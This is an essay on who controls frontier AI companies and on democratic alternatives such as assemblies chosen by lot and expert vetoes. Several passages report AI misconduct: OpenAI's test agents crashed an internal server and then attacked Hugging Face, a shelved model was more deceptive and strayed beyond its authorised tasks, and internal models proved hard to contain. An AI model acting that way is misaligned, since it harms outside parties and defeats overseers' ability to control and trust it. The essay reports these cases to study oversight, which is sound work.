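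The trust had also left one of its seats on the board empty. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the trust's appointees held three of the six filled seats in early October, and the chief executive could break ties. The agreement that governs the trust is not public, so outsiders can't tell who could dissolve the trust or how. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says that the trust can stop company decisions. But the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit rule giving even the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model. The trust has appointed directors but apparently has never removed one.

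Anthropic's legal form gives its directors some freedom to put safety before profit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This makes it harder for investors to sue directors who turn down a profitable but dangerous product. But the legal form doesn't force directors to turn down such a product. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also say the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

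On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Almost all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concern about safety, so the episode doesn't show how the board would have fared in a dispute about a dangerous model. It does show that a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive may have little effect if employees and investors can go elsewhere.

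In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Altman or a designee normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" in safety decisions (Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*).

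The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, welcomes this but notes that nobody outside the company knows which models the committee delayed or why.

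It also doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. The members work part-time, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff for this work. Almost every director of the foundation is also a director of the company. In September the OpenAI Foundation added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He is the second foundation director, after Kolter, without a vote on the company's board. The foundation's stake in the company is worth nearly $200 billion, so halting an important model might greatly reduce the money it can give away.

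Regulators can overrule any of these people but have few powers suited to doing so. The attorneys general of California and Delaware won 20 concessions from OpenAI because they could have blocked its restructuring, an opportunity that may not come again. The Commerce Department used an export law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow safety plans, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

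Courts usually act after the damage is done. California sued OpenAI on November 16 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). Such a case could make other companies more careful. Courts can also make people answer questions under oath, which is how the public learned that OpenAI's committee had delayed models.

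### How the checks worked in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI gave up revenue in a very competitive market, which is good evidence that its tests can affect its decisions, although it wrote the standards itself and could change them.

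A check on releases does not prevent a model from causing harm before release, as OpenAI's did in July. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI patched the server and resumed testing three days later, and the agents then attacked Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier incidents. If nobody had, the committee had no chance to use its powers.

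On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

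Keeping the best models inside the companies would protect the public from misuse by outsiders. It would also give a few executives exclusive access to them, which Forethought lists as a risk factor for a coup, and voters would know even less about what the models can do. Axios relied on staff who were willing to talk, so we don't know how common their fears are.

Staff may become less willing to talk if they could lose their jobs for it. On October 9 OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with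 METR, an outside body that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job (Associated Press, October 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

Outsiders can't judge which account is right without seeing the messages. A company needs some rules about secrets, since stolen model designs could be dangerous. But the researchers wrote that the dismissals seemed to have discouraged open disagreement about safety. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who don't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide to say nothing to outsiders.

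Anthropic had committed to pausing development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the commitments that would have bound it even if its rivals carried on. Its policy required the board to approve such changes after consulting the trust, so these bodies either agreed with the change or chose not to prevent it. In November more than a thousand people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision (The Next Web, November 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*).

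A careful company could sensibly drop the promise, because if it stops alone, less careful rivals may take the lead, leaving the danger as great as before. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing for investors as saying that any general slowdown has to cover the whole industry, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if AI doesn't speed up its own research. Better governance of one company would not remove this pressure. A well-intentioned board would still have to decide whether pausing alone did any good, so some of the necessary control has to be over the industry as a whole.

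### Sharing income and sharing control

People who want economic democracy have proposed several changes to who owns and controls AI companies. Some proposals would share the companies' money, and others would share the power to make decisions.

| Remedy | Who gains control | Who gains income |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Government officials | The treasury |
| Worker seats on the board | Employees | Nobody new |
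| Citizen seats on the board | Representatives of the public | Nobody new |
| Shared dividends | Nobody new | Everyone |
| Antitrust (breaking up big companies) | More executives | Mostly the same shareholders at first |

Both kinds of change affect risk, because people take too many risks when their share of the gain is much larger than their share of the loss.

Dividends are the simplest remedy. Since the 1970s, Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a fund that pays every resident a yearly dividend. A similar fund for AI could support people who lost their jobs, but it would give them no power to stop a dangerous project and a new reason to want it to continue. That incentive would help if voters would otherwise block useful technology, and would be a problem if they underestimate its dangers.

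Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity but will keep the controlling vote, so they have less to gain personally from the company's success and the same power over it. This should make a founder who wanted the money for personal use more cautious, but it may not affect one who hopes to cure diseases with it, because a larger fortune would pay for more cures. The company has also put about 5% of its shares into a public-benefit fund that it controls.

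Putting employees on a board might improve its information more than its motives. Engineers often know about near-misses that executives don't, and a worker on the board could report them directly. Members of German works councils also have strong legal protection against dismissal, which would be valuable to a safety researcher. Anthropic has given its employees a special class of shares, but these carry votes only on a limited set of matters (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the shares as tie-breakers.

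Workers who own shares in an AI company can also profit from dangerous development. When OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in 2023, many of them were about to sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. They may also have acted out of loyalty or doubts about the directors. Still, a worker whose savings depend on the next model has much the same incentive as an investor, and probably has a larger share of their wealth at stake.

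Employees hold half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, and the German state of Lower Saxony owns shares that carry 20% of the shareholder votes. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could cheat emissions tests. The board may not have known, but the case shows that workers and a regional government can share control of a company for decades without stopping it from harming outsiders. The state's politicians wanted to protect jobs in Lower Saxony, while most of the people who breathed the fumes lived elsewhere.

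Citizen seats would bring in people who are exposed to the danger but own no shares in the company. These members might be too cautious, since people who gain little from a useful model have little reason to accept even a small risk. They would also need technical staff and full access to the company's incident records, or they would face the same difficulties as OpenAI's part-time committee. If they had to keep everything they learned secret, the public would have to trust them almost as blindly as it now trusts the directors.

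In a small survey by Ojanen and colleagues, the policies that European AI experts considered desirable but less probable included new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance. The experts' most common worry about AI's effect on democratic societies was concentration of power, which 55% chose.

Antitrust law could reduce that concentration without state ownership. Goldstein and Salib favour this approach and cite the United States' break-up of Standard Oil in 1911. Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in all 34 of the new companies, so a break-up spreads control more quickly than wealth. A serious drawback of breaking up AI companies is that more of them would be racing each other, and each could release a dangerous model without the others' consent.

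Antitrust law might also discourage companies from slowing down together. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, September 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow legal waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*). Clear guidance would probably help companies share safety information without fearing that a court would treat it as price-fixing.

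### Would a state-owned company be safer?

A company owned by the whole public would in theory take everyone's losses into account, but the officials running it would have their own reasons to hurry, such as beating a foreign rival or announcing a success before an election. The government would also have to regulate a company it owned, which might make it reluctant to find fault. And the head of government would directly command the best AI, which is dangerous if Forethought is right about what a coup would need.

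Soviet state industry had a poor safety record even before Chernobyl. On September 29, 1957, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals and contaminated a large area. The plant had no shareholders pressing for profits, but its managers had to produce plutonium for the arms race. The government eventually moved more than 10,000 people out of the area and did not publicly acknowledge the accident until 1989.

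Less than two weeks later, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. It also belonged to a state, this one with an elected government, and was also making material for nuclear weapons under pressure to finish quickly. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan published a summary of the inquiry but kept the full report secret, partly to protect nuclear cooperation with the United States. The government released it only about thirty years later, but the British public knew at once that there had been a fire. State ownership did not remove the pressure to take risks in either country, but the elected government hid much less of what happened.

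Goldstein and Salib raise a different objection to collective ownership. They argue that it weakens the incentive to use resources well, and that Soviet planners failed because they lacked the information that prices carry. Much of what workers and customers know is hard to put into words, so even a very capable AI planner might not collect it. This is a good argument about growth, but it matters less for existential risk, because inefficiency might only slow the AI industry down, though a faster and more reckless industry could then overtake it.

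Governments can also own part of a company without running it. In 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It got no board seat and promised to vote with the directors on most matters, so taxpayers gained a share of the profits but very little control. A government could instead hold a special share that carried no right to profits but let it block specified decisions, such as training a model above a certain size. The share would give it no financial reason to approve dangerous projects. Like other powers to halt AI development, the veto would need clear rules and outside review.

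### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Citizens do not necessarily gain control of a company when their government does. The US military was using Anthropic's model Claude when the company asked for assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

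Courts have disagreed over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*).

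The Pentagon has a serious democratic argument, because its leaders answer to an elected president and nobody elected Amodei. If a company could decide how the military may use its products, a few executives would be making defence policy. Many people who agree with Anthropic about surveillance would be alarmed if a weapons maker with different opinions claimed the same right.

But voters had not settled the question either. They had elected a president who appoints the Pentagon's leaders, and those leaders negotiated the terms with one company, without a vote in Congress. Most citizens saw a dispute between two small groups and could not overrule either one before the next election. Democratic control would require something more like a law, passed after public debate and enforced by courts, that set out when the government could use AI for surveillance and weapons. Both the company and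 the Pentagon would have to follow it.

Until there is such a law, a supplier's ability to refuse may be worth keeping as a check, especially if AI replaces soldiers and officials who might have refused. The appeals court's majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. By that reasoning, a company that trained its models to refuse to help with a coup might also count as a risk.

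The public also knows little about how the military uses these systems. The Pentagon's Maven system, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, helped choose targets in the war with Iran. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26 (Newsweek, November 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. Voters can't judge whether the military used the model responsibly when even the head of the company that built it doesn't know how it was used.

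### What the public wants and what it gets

Americans have told pollsters fairly consistently that they want more caution with AI. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found in the same year that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none at all, while 5% supported fast development with little regulation. In YouGov's July 2026 poll, most Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, which suggests that these attitudes have lasted.

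People give up nothing by giving these answers. Someone can want AI to slow down and still vote mainly on prices or immigration, and more than a billion people use the products they say are arriving too fast. Politicians may reasonably guess they can ignore this preference for a while.

Governments may also listen to wealthy people and interest groups before other citizens. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with what Americans of different incomes wanted. When four in five people around the 90th percentile of income supported a change, the government made it about 45% of the time, compared with about 18% when only one in five did. Organised interest groups also had a large effect. After accounting for these groups and the opinions of high earners, Gilens and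 Page found that the opinions of people on middle incomes had almost no effect. Many newspapers took this to mean that the United States was an oligarchy.

Critics replied that the rich and the middle class mostly want the same things. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Omar Bashir used simulations to show that Gilens and Page's method tends to underestimate the middle class's influence, because the two groups' opinions are so similar that their effects are hard to separate.

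The data don't establish that the middle class has no power of its own, though Gilens and Page can correctly answer that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too don't have much power. The critics' objections weaken the finding about interest groups less, and that finding is more relevant to AI. The top tenth of earners includes many dentists, engineers and spouses of teachers, who may worry about AI as much as anyone, whereas AI companies have lobbyists and a very large stake in the rules.

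Industry pressure seems to weaken AI rules more reliably than it prevents them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures for the largest AI models and that much of the industry opposed. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires less of companies. But in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, which many technology companies and investors had wanted.

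A company that supports regulation may also want to write it. In October a draft AI bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and thought it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Companies know more than legislators about how frontier models work, so excluding them would be foolish, but legislators without their own technical staff may have trouble telling which clauses protect the public and which protect the company that wrote them.

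### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a campaign group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It supported candidates who favoured light national rules for AI. Other groups supported candidates who wanted stronger safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to one of these groups, Public First Action. Voters therefore heard much of the argument from advertisements that rival AI interests had helped to pay for.

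The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), the industry's campaign groups did poorly and the pro-safety ones did well. This counts against the idea that companies can buy the AI policy they want, at least when the other side also has money. It doesn't prove that money doesn't matter, because a large campaign fund can keep legislators quiet if they fear becoming its next target, and election results wouldn't show that. The pro-safety groups may also have picked candidates who were going to win anyway.

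The election also gave Congress no clear instructions about existential risk. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters who dislike data centres could slow AI development for reasons unrelated to safety, or they might be satisfied with cheaper electricity.

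Strong AI legislation has nevertheless become much more likely, according to Transformer. A bill would need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, so it could fail even if most voters and most members of Congress supported it. But Congress can investigate without the president's consent, and WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas once the new members take their seats in January 2027. Committees could then require executives to testify about the internal models that worried their staff, and ask OpenAI's foundation what it knew before the attack on Hugging Face.

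## Assemblies chosen by lot, expert vetoes and other alternatives to elections

Some philosophers think elections will always be a poor way of telling governments what to do about existential risk. They want societies to try other ways of choosing or checking their rulers, such as filling legislatures by lot or giving experts a veto.

### Porter and Gibbons's argument

Porter and Gibbons start from the theory of John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. These imaginary people, whom Rawls called the parties, don't know their wealth, talents or religion, or even which generation they belong to. Rawls thought they would insist on equal basic liberties, including equal political liberty. Porter and Gibbons disagree about that last liberty, in four steps:

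1. The parties would care greatly about existential risk. They might belong to the generation that suffers the catastrophe, and other rights are worth little to people who are dead or permanently enslaved.
2. They would know that many voters are ignorant and irrational, and that elections reward short-termism.
3. They would also know that nobody has found out which political system minimises existential risk, since most possible systems have never existed.
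4. They would therefore have some reason not to make equal political liberty a requirement of justice, because that would rule out systems that might be safer.

Porter and Gibbons do not claim that any particular system is safer than democracy, or that the parties should drop the requirement after weighing everything. Rawls's main argument for equal political liberty was that it supports citizens' self-respect, and Porter and Gibbons do not try to settle how much that matters.

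Porter and Gibbons call their alternative political experimentalism. A society could try systems without equal suffrage, but only if it kept all the other protections in Rawls's theory, such as freedom of conscience and fair equality of opportunity. Any inequality in political power would also have to benefit the people who had less of it. This excludes ordinary dictatorships. They compare such inequalities with judicial review, which Rawls accepted. Letting only judges interpret the constitution doesn't imply that other citizens matter less.

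They doubt that reforming democracy would be enough. A constitution that protected future generations might replace ignorant short-termism with ignorant long-termism. Of the reforms they consider, they expect the most from legislative chambers chosen by lot, whose members would hear from experts and have time to think. But these chambers would have mainly advisory powers, and a chamber that screened out especially ignorant citizens might do better.

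### Doubt about democracy and the risks of leaving it

Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a man who has to bet on several horse races without time to study the horses. He sees one colt hobble past with three legs in casts. The other horses could be in worse condition, but he has reason to doubt that the colt will win every race.

The comparison supports their modest conclusion, but replacing elections also requires a reason to favor a particular alternative. Some untried system may well be better than elected government, but one picked at random would probably be worse. Several political systems that were untested when they were adopted in the twentieth century turned out far worse than the elected governments they replaced.

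An experiment could supply the missing evidence only if researchers could tell whether it had worked, and humanity's survival would be almost no evidence that it had. If the chance of an existential catastrophe is one in six per century, as Ord estimates, humanity has a 96% chance of surviving the next 20 years. Halving the risk would raise that to 98%, and one country's experiment would usually change the worldwide risk by much less. Researchers would have to rely on indirect signs, such as how well the government inspected laboratories or maintained vaccine stocks. Porter and Gibbons leave open how long an experiment should last and what would count as success.

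Some experiments would also be hard to end. If a country takes the vote away from people who fail a test, those people can't vote to get it back. In 1898 Louisiana adopted literacy and property tests but exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers could vote before 1867, nearly all of whom were white. The number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904. Congress did not suspend the literacy test until 1965.

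Porter and Gibbons's principles would forbid what Louisiana did, since it harmed the people it excluded. But somebody has to judge whether an experiment causes such harm, and in Louisiana the people who had gained power made that judgment. The federal government provided the remedy. A country that ran a similar experiment nationally would have no higher authority to correct it.

Experiments are easier to reverse if they are local, expire automatically, and leave an elected legislature able to stop them. But these limits also make them less informative. A town has no army, so a successful trial there wouldn't show whether the same system could prevent a coup.

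### Giving experts a veto

Epistocracy gives more political power to people judged more knowledgeable. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Jason Brennan. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes several versions of his proposal. Citizens might have to pass an exam, such as the civics part of the US citizenship test, before voting, or might earn extra votes by passing it. In another version, an "epistocratic council" could veto any democratic decision.

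The veto would change elections least, because everybody would keep an equal vote. *Rise of the Libertarian Technocrats*, a critical Brookings review of Brennan's work, reports that he has described the US Supreme Court as a council of this kind. According to the review, changing who can vote probably would not affect policy much, because so many institutions already stand between voters and decisions. If so, ignorant voters do less harm than Porter and Gibbons fear, and excluding them would help less.

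A council of experts with a veto could stop a legislature from funding reckless research, but it couldn't make the legislature stockpile vaccines or regulate a dangerous technology. Much existential risk comes from governments that fail to act. The council could even block a safety law that its members thought unnecessary.

Simon Goldstein, who defends democracy for the far future with Salib, raised another objection in 2026 that could apply even to a competent council. *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem* uses Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which the vote makes the rich's promise to share wealth believable. But members of an expert council would probably want different things from the typical voter, and they could block redistribution while everyone kept the vote.

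In the earlier example, the poor receive 60 a year with redistribution, 40 without it, and 50 after a revolution. If the council blocks redistribution in a quarter of years, they average 55 and still prefer peace. If it does so in more than half, they average less than 50 and have a reason to revolt. If a revolution would give them 57, blocking redistribution in more than 15% of years would be enough to give them that reason. Goldstein shows that the veto always narrows the range of conditions in which democracy prevents a revolution, but does not establish by how much, or how this compares with democracy's own failures to keep its promises.

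A narrower veto would mostly escape this objection. Few people would revolt because a council of virologists could stop experiments on dangerous pathogens. But the council would have to stay within its limits, and the government would have to appoint its members honestly. In *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, Gibbons discusses the worry that incumbents would use epistocratic institutions to empower their own supporters. A president who filled the council with allies could keep blocking laws after losing an election.

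### Choosing legislators by lot

Sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lot, would replace elections. In *Lottocracy* (2024), the philosopher Alex Guerrero argues that elections lead politicians to play down long-term catastrophic dangers. In UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast Alex Guerrero* (2023), Guerrero gives the example of a petrol tax, which legislators chosen by lot could support without fear of losing their seats.

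Guerrero's book proposes replacing the US Congress with 20 legislatures, each with 450 members and responsible for a single subject, such as health care or trade, according to a review by Greene (2026), *Lottocracy*. Members would serve three years, with a third leaving each year, according to another review, Boston Review's *Lottocracy*. Advocacy groups and citizens would suggest proposals, and the more experienced members would choose which to consider. The whole legislature would then hear from experts, campaigners and people affected, discuss the options, and pass laws.

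Greene reports that citizens would have about a 12% chance of serving at some point in their lives. Most of that chance must come from state and local bodies, because the national legislatures would need only 3,000 new members a year. About four million Americans turn 18 each year, so the chance of serving nationally would be less than one in a thousand.

Boston Review's *The Case for Abolishing Elections* describes Landemore's proposal to hand government to large groups of randomly selected citizens. *The Green Case for a Randomly Selected Chamber* (Verret-Hamelin and Vandamme, 2021) defends a chamber chosen by lot as a way to deal with environmental damage that will burden future people.

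Members of an assembly chosen by lot don't have to win re-election, so they have one less reason to neglect the future, but sortition doesn't give them a reason to care about it. If they ignored the danger of a pandemic, they would probably finish their term without one, just as an elected government would. Whether they chose to prepare would depend largely on what ordinary people want after hearing the evidence.

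Single-subject legislatures might also handle existential risk badly. An engineered pandemic could be a matter for the legislature for health, science or defence, and each might leave it to the others. Guerrero proposes further assemblies to coordinate them, but these would first have to notice that no legislature was dealing with the risk.

Lobbyists could still have a lot of influence. The review in Boston Review points out that few besides special interests would have the time and money to prepare proposals for an obscure legislature on water quality. The experts who advise it might also depend on industry. Citizens who wanted to influence all 20 legislatures would need organisations much like political parties to keep track of them. *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (Landa and Pevnick, 2020) also argues against sortition as a remedy for the faults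 of elections.

### Nobody can vote the members out

Voters can remove an elected government that fails. Members of an assembly chosen by lot leave after a fixed term whether they did well or badly, and their successors have made no promises to anyone. Choosing members by lot for a fixed term makes it hard for one person to stay in power, which is some protection against tyranny, but it also weakens the kind of pressure that made Parliament act on London's smog in the 1950s.

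Greene worries that mass movements for reform would have no obvious outlet under a randomly chosen legislature. She also cites the philosopher John Stuart Mill's view that a legislature needs an organised opposition to protect it from groupthink. Even a selfish opposition party has a reason to look for the government's mistakes and publicise them. Members of a randomly chosen legislature might disagree with each other, but none of them would gain power by exposing a neglected danger.

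Keeping an elected chamber alongside a randomly chosen one would preserve some of this pressure. But the elected chamber could ignore the randomly chosen one unless the latter could delay or block laws.

### What climate assemblies recommended

The best evidence about randomly chosen bodies comes from citizens' assemblies on climate change. Europe has held more than 200 climate assemblies and panels since 2018, according to *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026). Organisers usually invite people at random and then choose a balanced group from those who accept. For that paper's panel on energy use, the organisers balanced the group by age, gender, occupation, ethnicity, disability, place of residence, political views and concern about climate change.

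Balancing members by their level of concern matters because people who already care about a subject are more likely to give up their weekends to discuss it. The organisers of Britain's 2020 national climate assembly invited 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered for the 110 places. The organisers could match the volunteers to the population on opinions they had asked about, but not on traits they hadn't measured, such as patience or trust in government.

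President Macron set up a much larger assembly in 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests against a planned rise in the carbon tax and other measures. It brought together 150 randomly chosen citizens over nine months and cost €6.7 million (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022, *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*). The government asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice", and they produced 149 proposals.

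Giraudet and colleagues observed at the meetings that the committee running the assembly strongly influenced how members framed the problem. But the members were independent enough to take the carbon tax off the agenda, even though many economists consider it one of the cheapest ways to cut emissions. Legal and technical advisers helped them turn their ideas into detailed proposals.

*Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) reports that the French government carried out 20% of the convention's recommendations as written and another 51% in modified form. The government favoured proposals that offered incentives over those that imposed rules, and detailed proposals did better than vague ones. Some of the proposals were new to the political debate, so the assembly did more than repeat existing policy.

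How impressive this is depends on the modifications. Critics of the 2021 climate law said it discarded or weakened many of the assembly's proposals. The government also abandoned a referendum that was meant to be one of the assembly's most visible results (both are discussed on Verfassungsblog). In *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, Courant (2021) calls the episode a cautionary tale about a state making a promise it can't keep.

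The assembly also won little support from the wider public. Its members broadly agreed with each other but declined to put their proposals to a referendum, so elected politicians still had to persuade voters who had not spent nine months studying the problem. Irish assemblies on other subjects had more success. Three referendums followed them, and voters agreed with the assembly in two, on same-sex marriage and abortion.

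In December 2025, after seven weekends of discussion, a Dutch assembly of 175 people presented 23 climate proposals, 13 of them backed by more than 75% of members (IO+'s *Citizens climate assembly a test of political will to cooperate* (2025)). Later that month a German state parliament responded to a 51-member assembly by praising its work, promising further talks and saying that existing measures already reflected many of its recommendations (Mehr Demokratie's *Creating the best possible future*). Such responses make it hard to tell whether an assembly has changed anything.

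### How deliberation changes opinions

Deliberative polls measure changes of opinion more directly. A random sample of people answers a survey, reads briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts, and then answers the survey again. A control group answers the survey both times without the discussions. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group, the discussions probably account for about 10 of the 15 points.

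Deliberation can change opinions substantially. In the late 1990s, electricity companies in Texas held eight deliberative polls of their customers. On average, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies began investing in wind power, though its low cost and a 1999 state law also helped the industry grow.

The average doesn't show how individuals moved. Suppose three people rate a policy 2, 5 and 8 out of ten. If they end at 3, 6 and 9, each has moved up one point and they disagree as much as before. If they end at 8, 6 and 4, the average is the same, but the former opponent is now the strongest supporter. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* that studies focused on whether deliberation increases or decreases polarisation miss this kind of reshuffling. A uniform shift could result from a slanted briefing,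 but it could also result from good evidence.

In October 2025, researchers at Stanford held a deliberative poll on AI with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). Results from the Colorado group have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points because it was so small. Participants discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. The law doesn't cover the generative models that worry most researchers on existential risk.

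The AI companies Cohere and Meta, with Oracle and PayPal, helped convene another Stanford forum that autumn, on AI agents. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, it was meant to find out what an informed public would like AI to do for them. This could help companies make better products, but participants can't give a clear answer on whether companies should build more capable systems at all unless they are asked that too.

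### Assemblies and extinction

Few assemblies have considered anything that could cause human extinction. Climate assemblies come closest, but the French one had to find ways to meet an emissions target, not decide how much to spend on avoiding the worst possible warming.

Choosing the experts would be harder for AI than for climate change. Climate scientists agree on the basic facts, while AI researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction range from almost zero to near certainty. If all 150 members hear the same three speakers, they may all make the same mistake, so a large majority would be weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. Organisers could let rival groups of experts each choose speakers, though members would still have to decide whom to believe.

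Secrecy is another obstacle, because a government can't safely show 150 members of the public how to make a pathogen more infectious. An assembly could still decide who should approve experiments of this kind, or how much risk is acceptable in return for faster medical progress. These are partly questions of value, on which Dahl thought experts had no special authority. Assemblies seem better suited to them than to judging whether a particular laboratory is safe.

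A national assembly also represents only one country. In 2021 the Global Assembly met online to discuss climate change. Its 100 members came from places around the world chosen by a lottery weighted by population. They presented a declaration at that year's UN climate conference but had no power over any government.

Cremer and Kemp also want to use deliberation to find out what people want from the distant future. Assemblies could do this even if governments ignored their recommendations. Existential risk researchers would then learn whether their values are as unusual as Cremer and Kemp suspect.

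### Testing political systems in games

Špecián suggests testing new kinds of democracy online, where failures would be survivable. On this "digital playground", groups would try different ways of making decisions, and people could leave badly run groups for better ones. Every system would have to let all its members take part and let their preferences determine the result. Špecián hopes competition would eliminate bad designs and improve good ones.

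One alternative is quadratic voting, in which people receive a fixed number of credits and use up the square of the number of votes they cast on each issue. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one issue or five votes on each of four. Suppose ten people in a group of 100 are very worried about a dangerous project and cast ten votes each against it, while the other 90 cast one vote each for it. The project loses by 100 votes to 90. A worried minority can block a project this way, but a small group that stood to profit from it could get it approved the same way.

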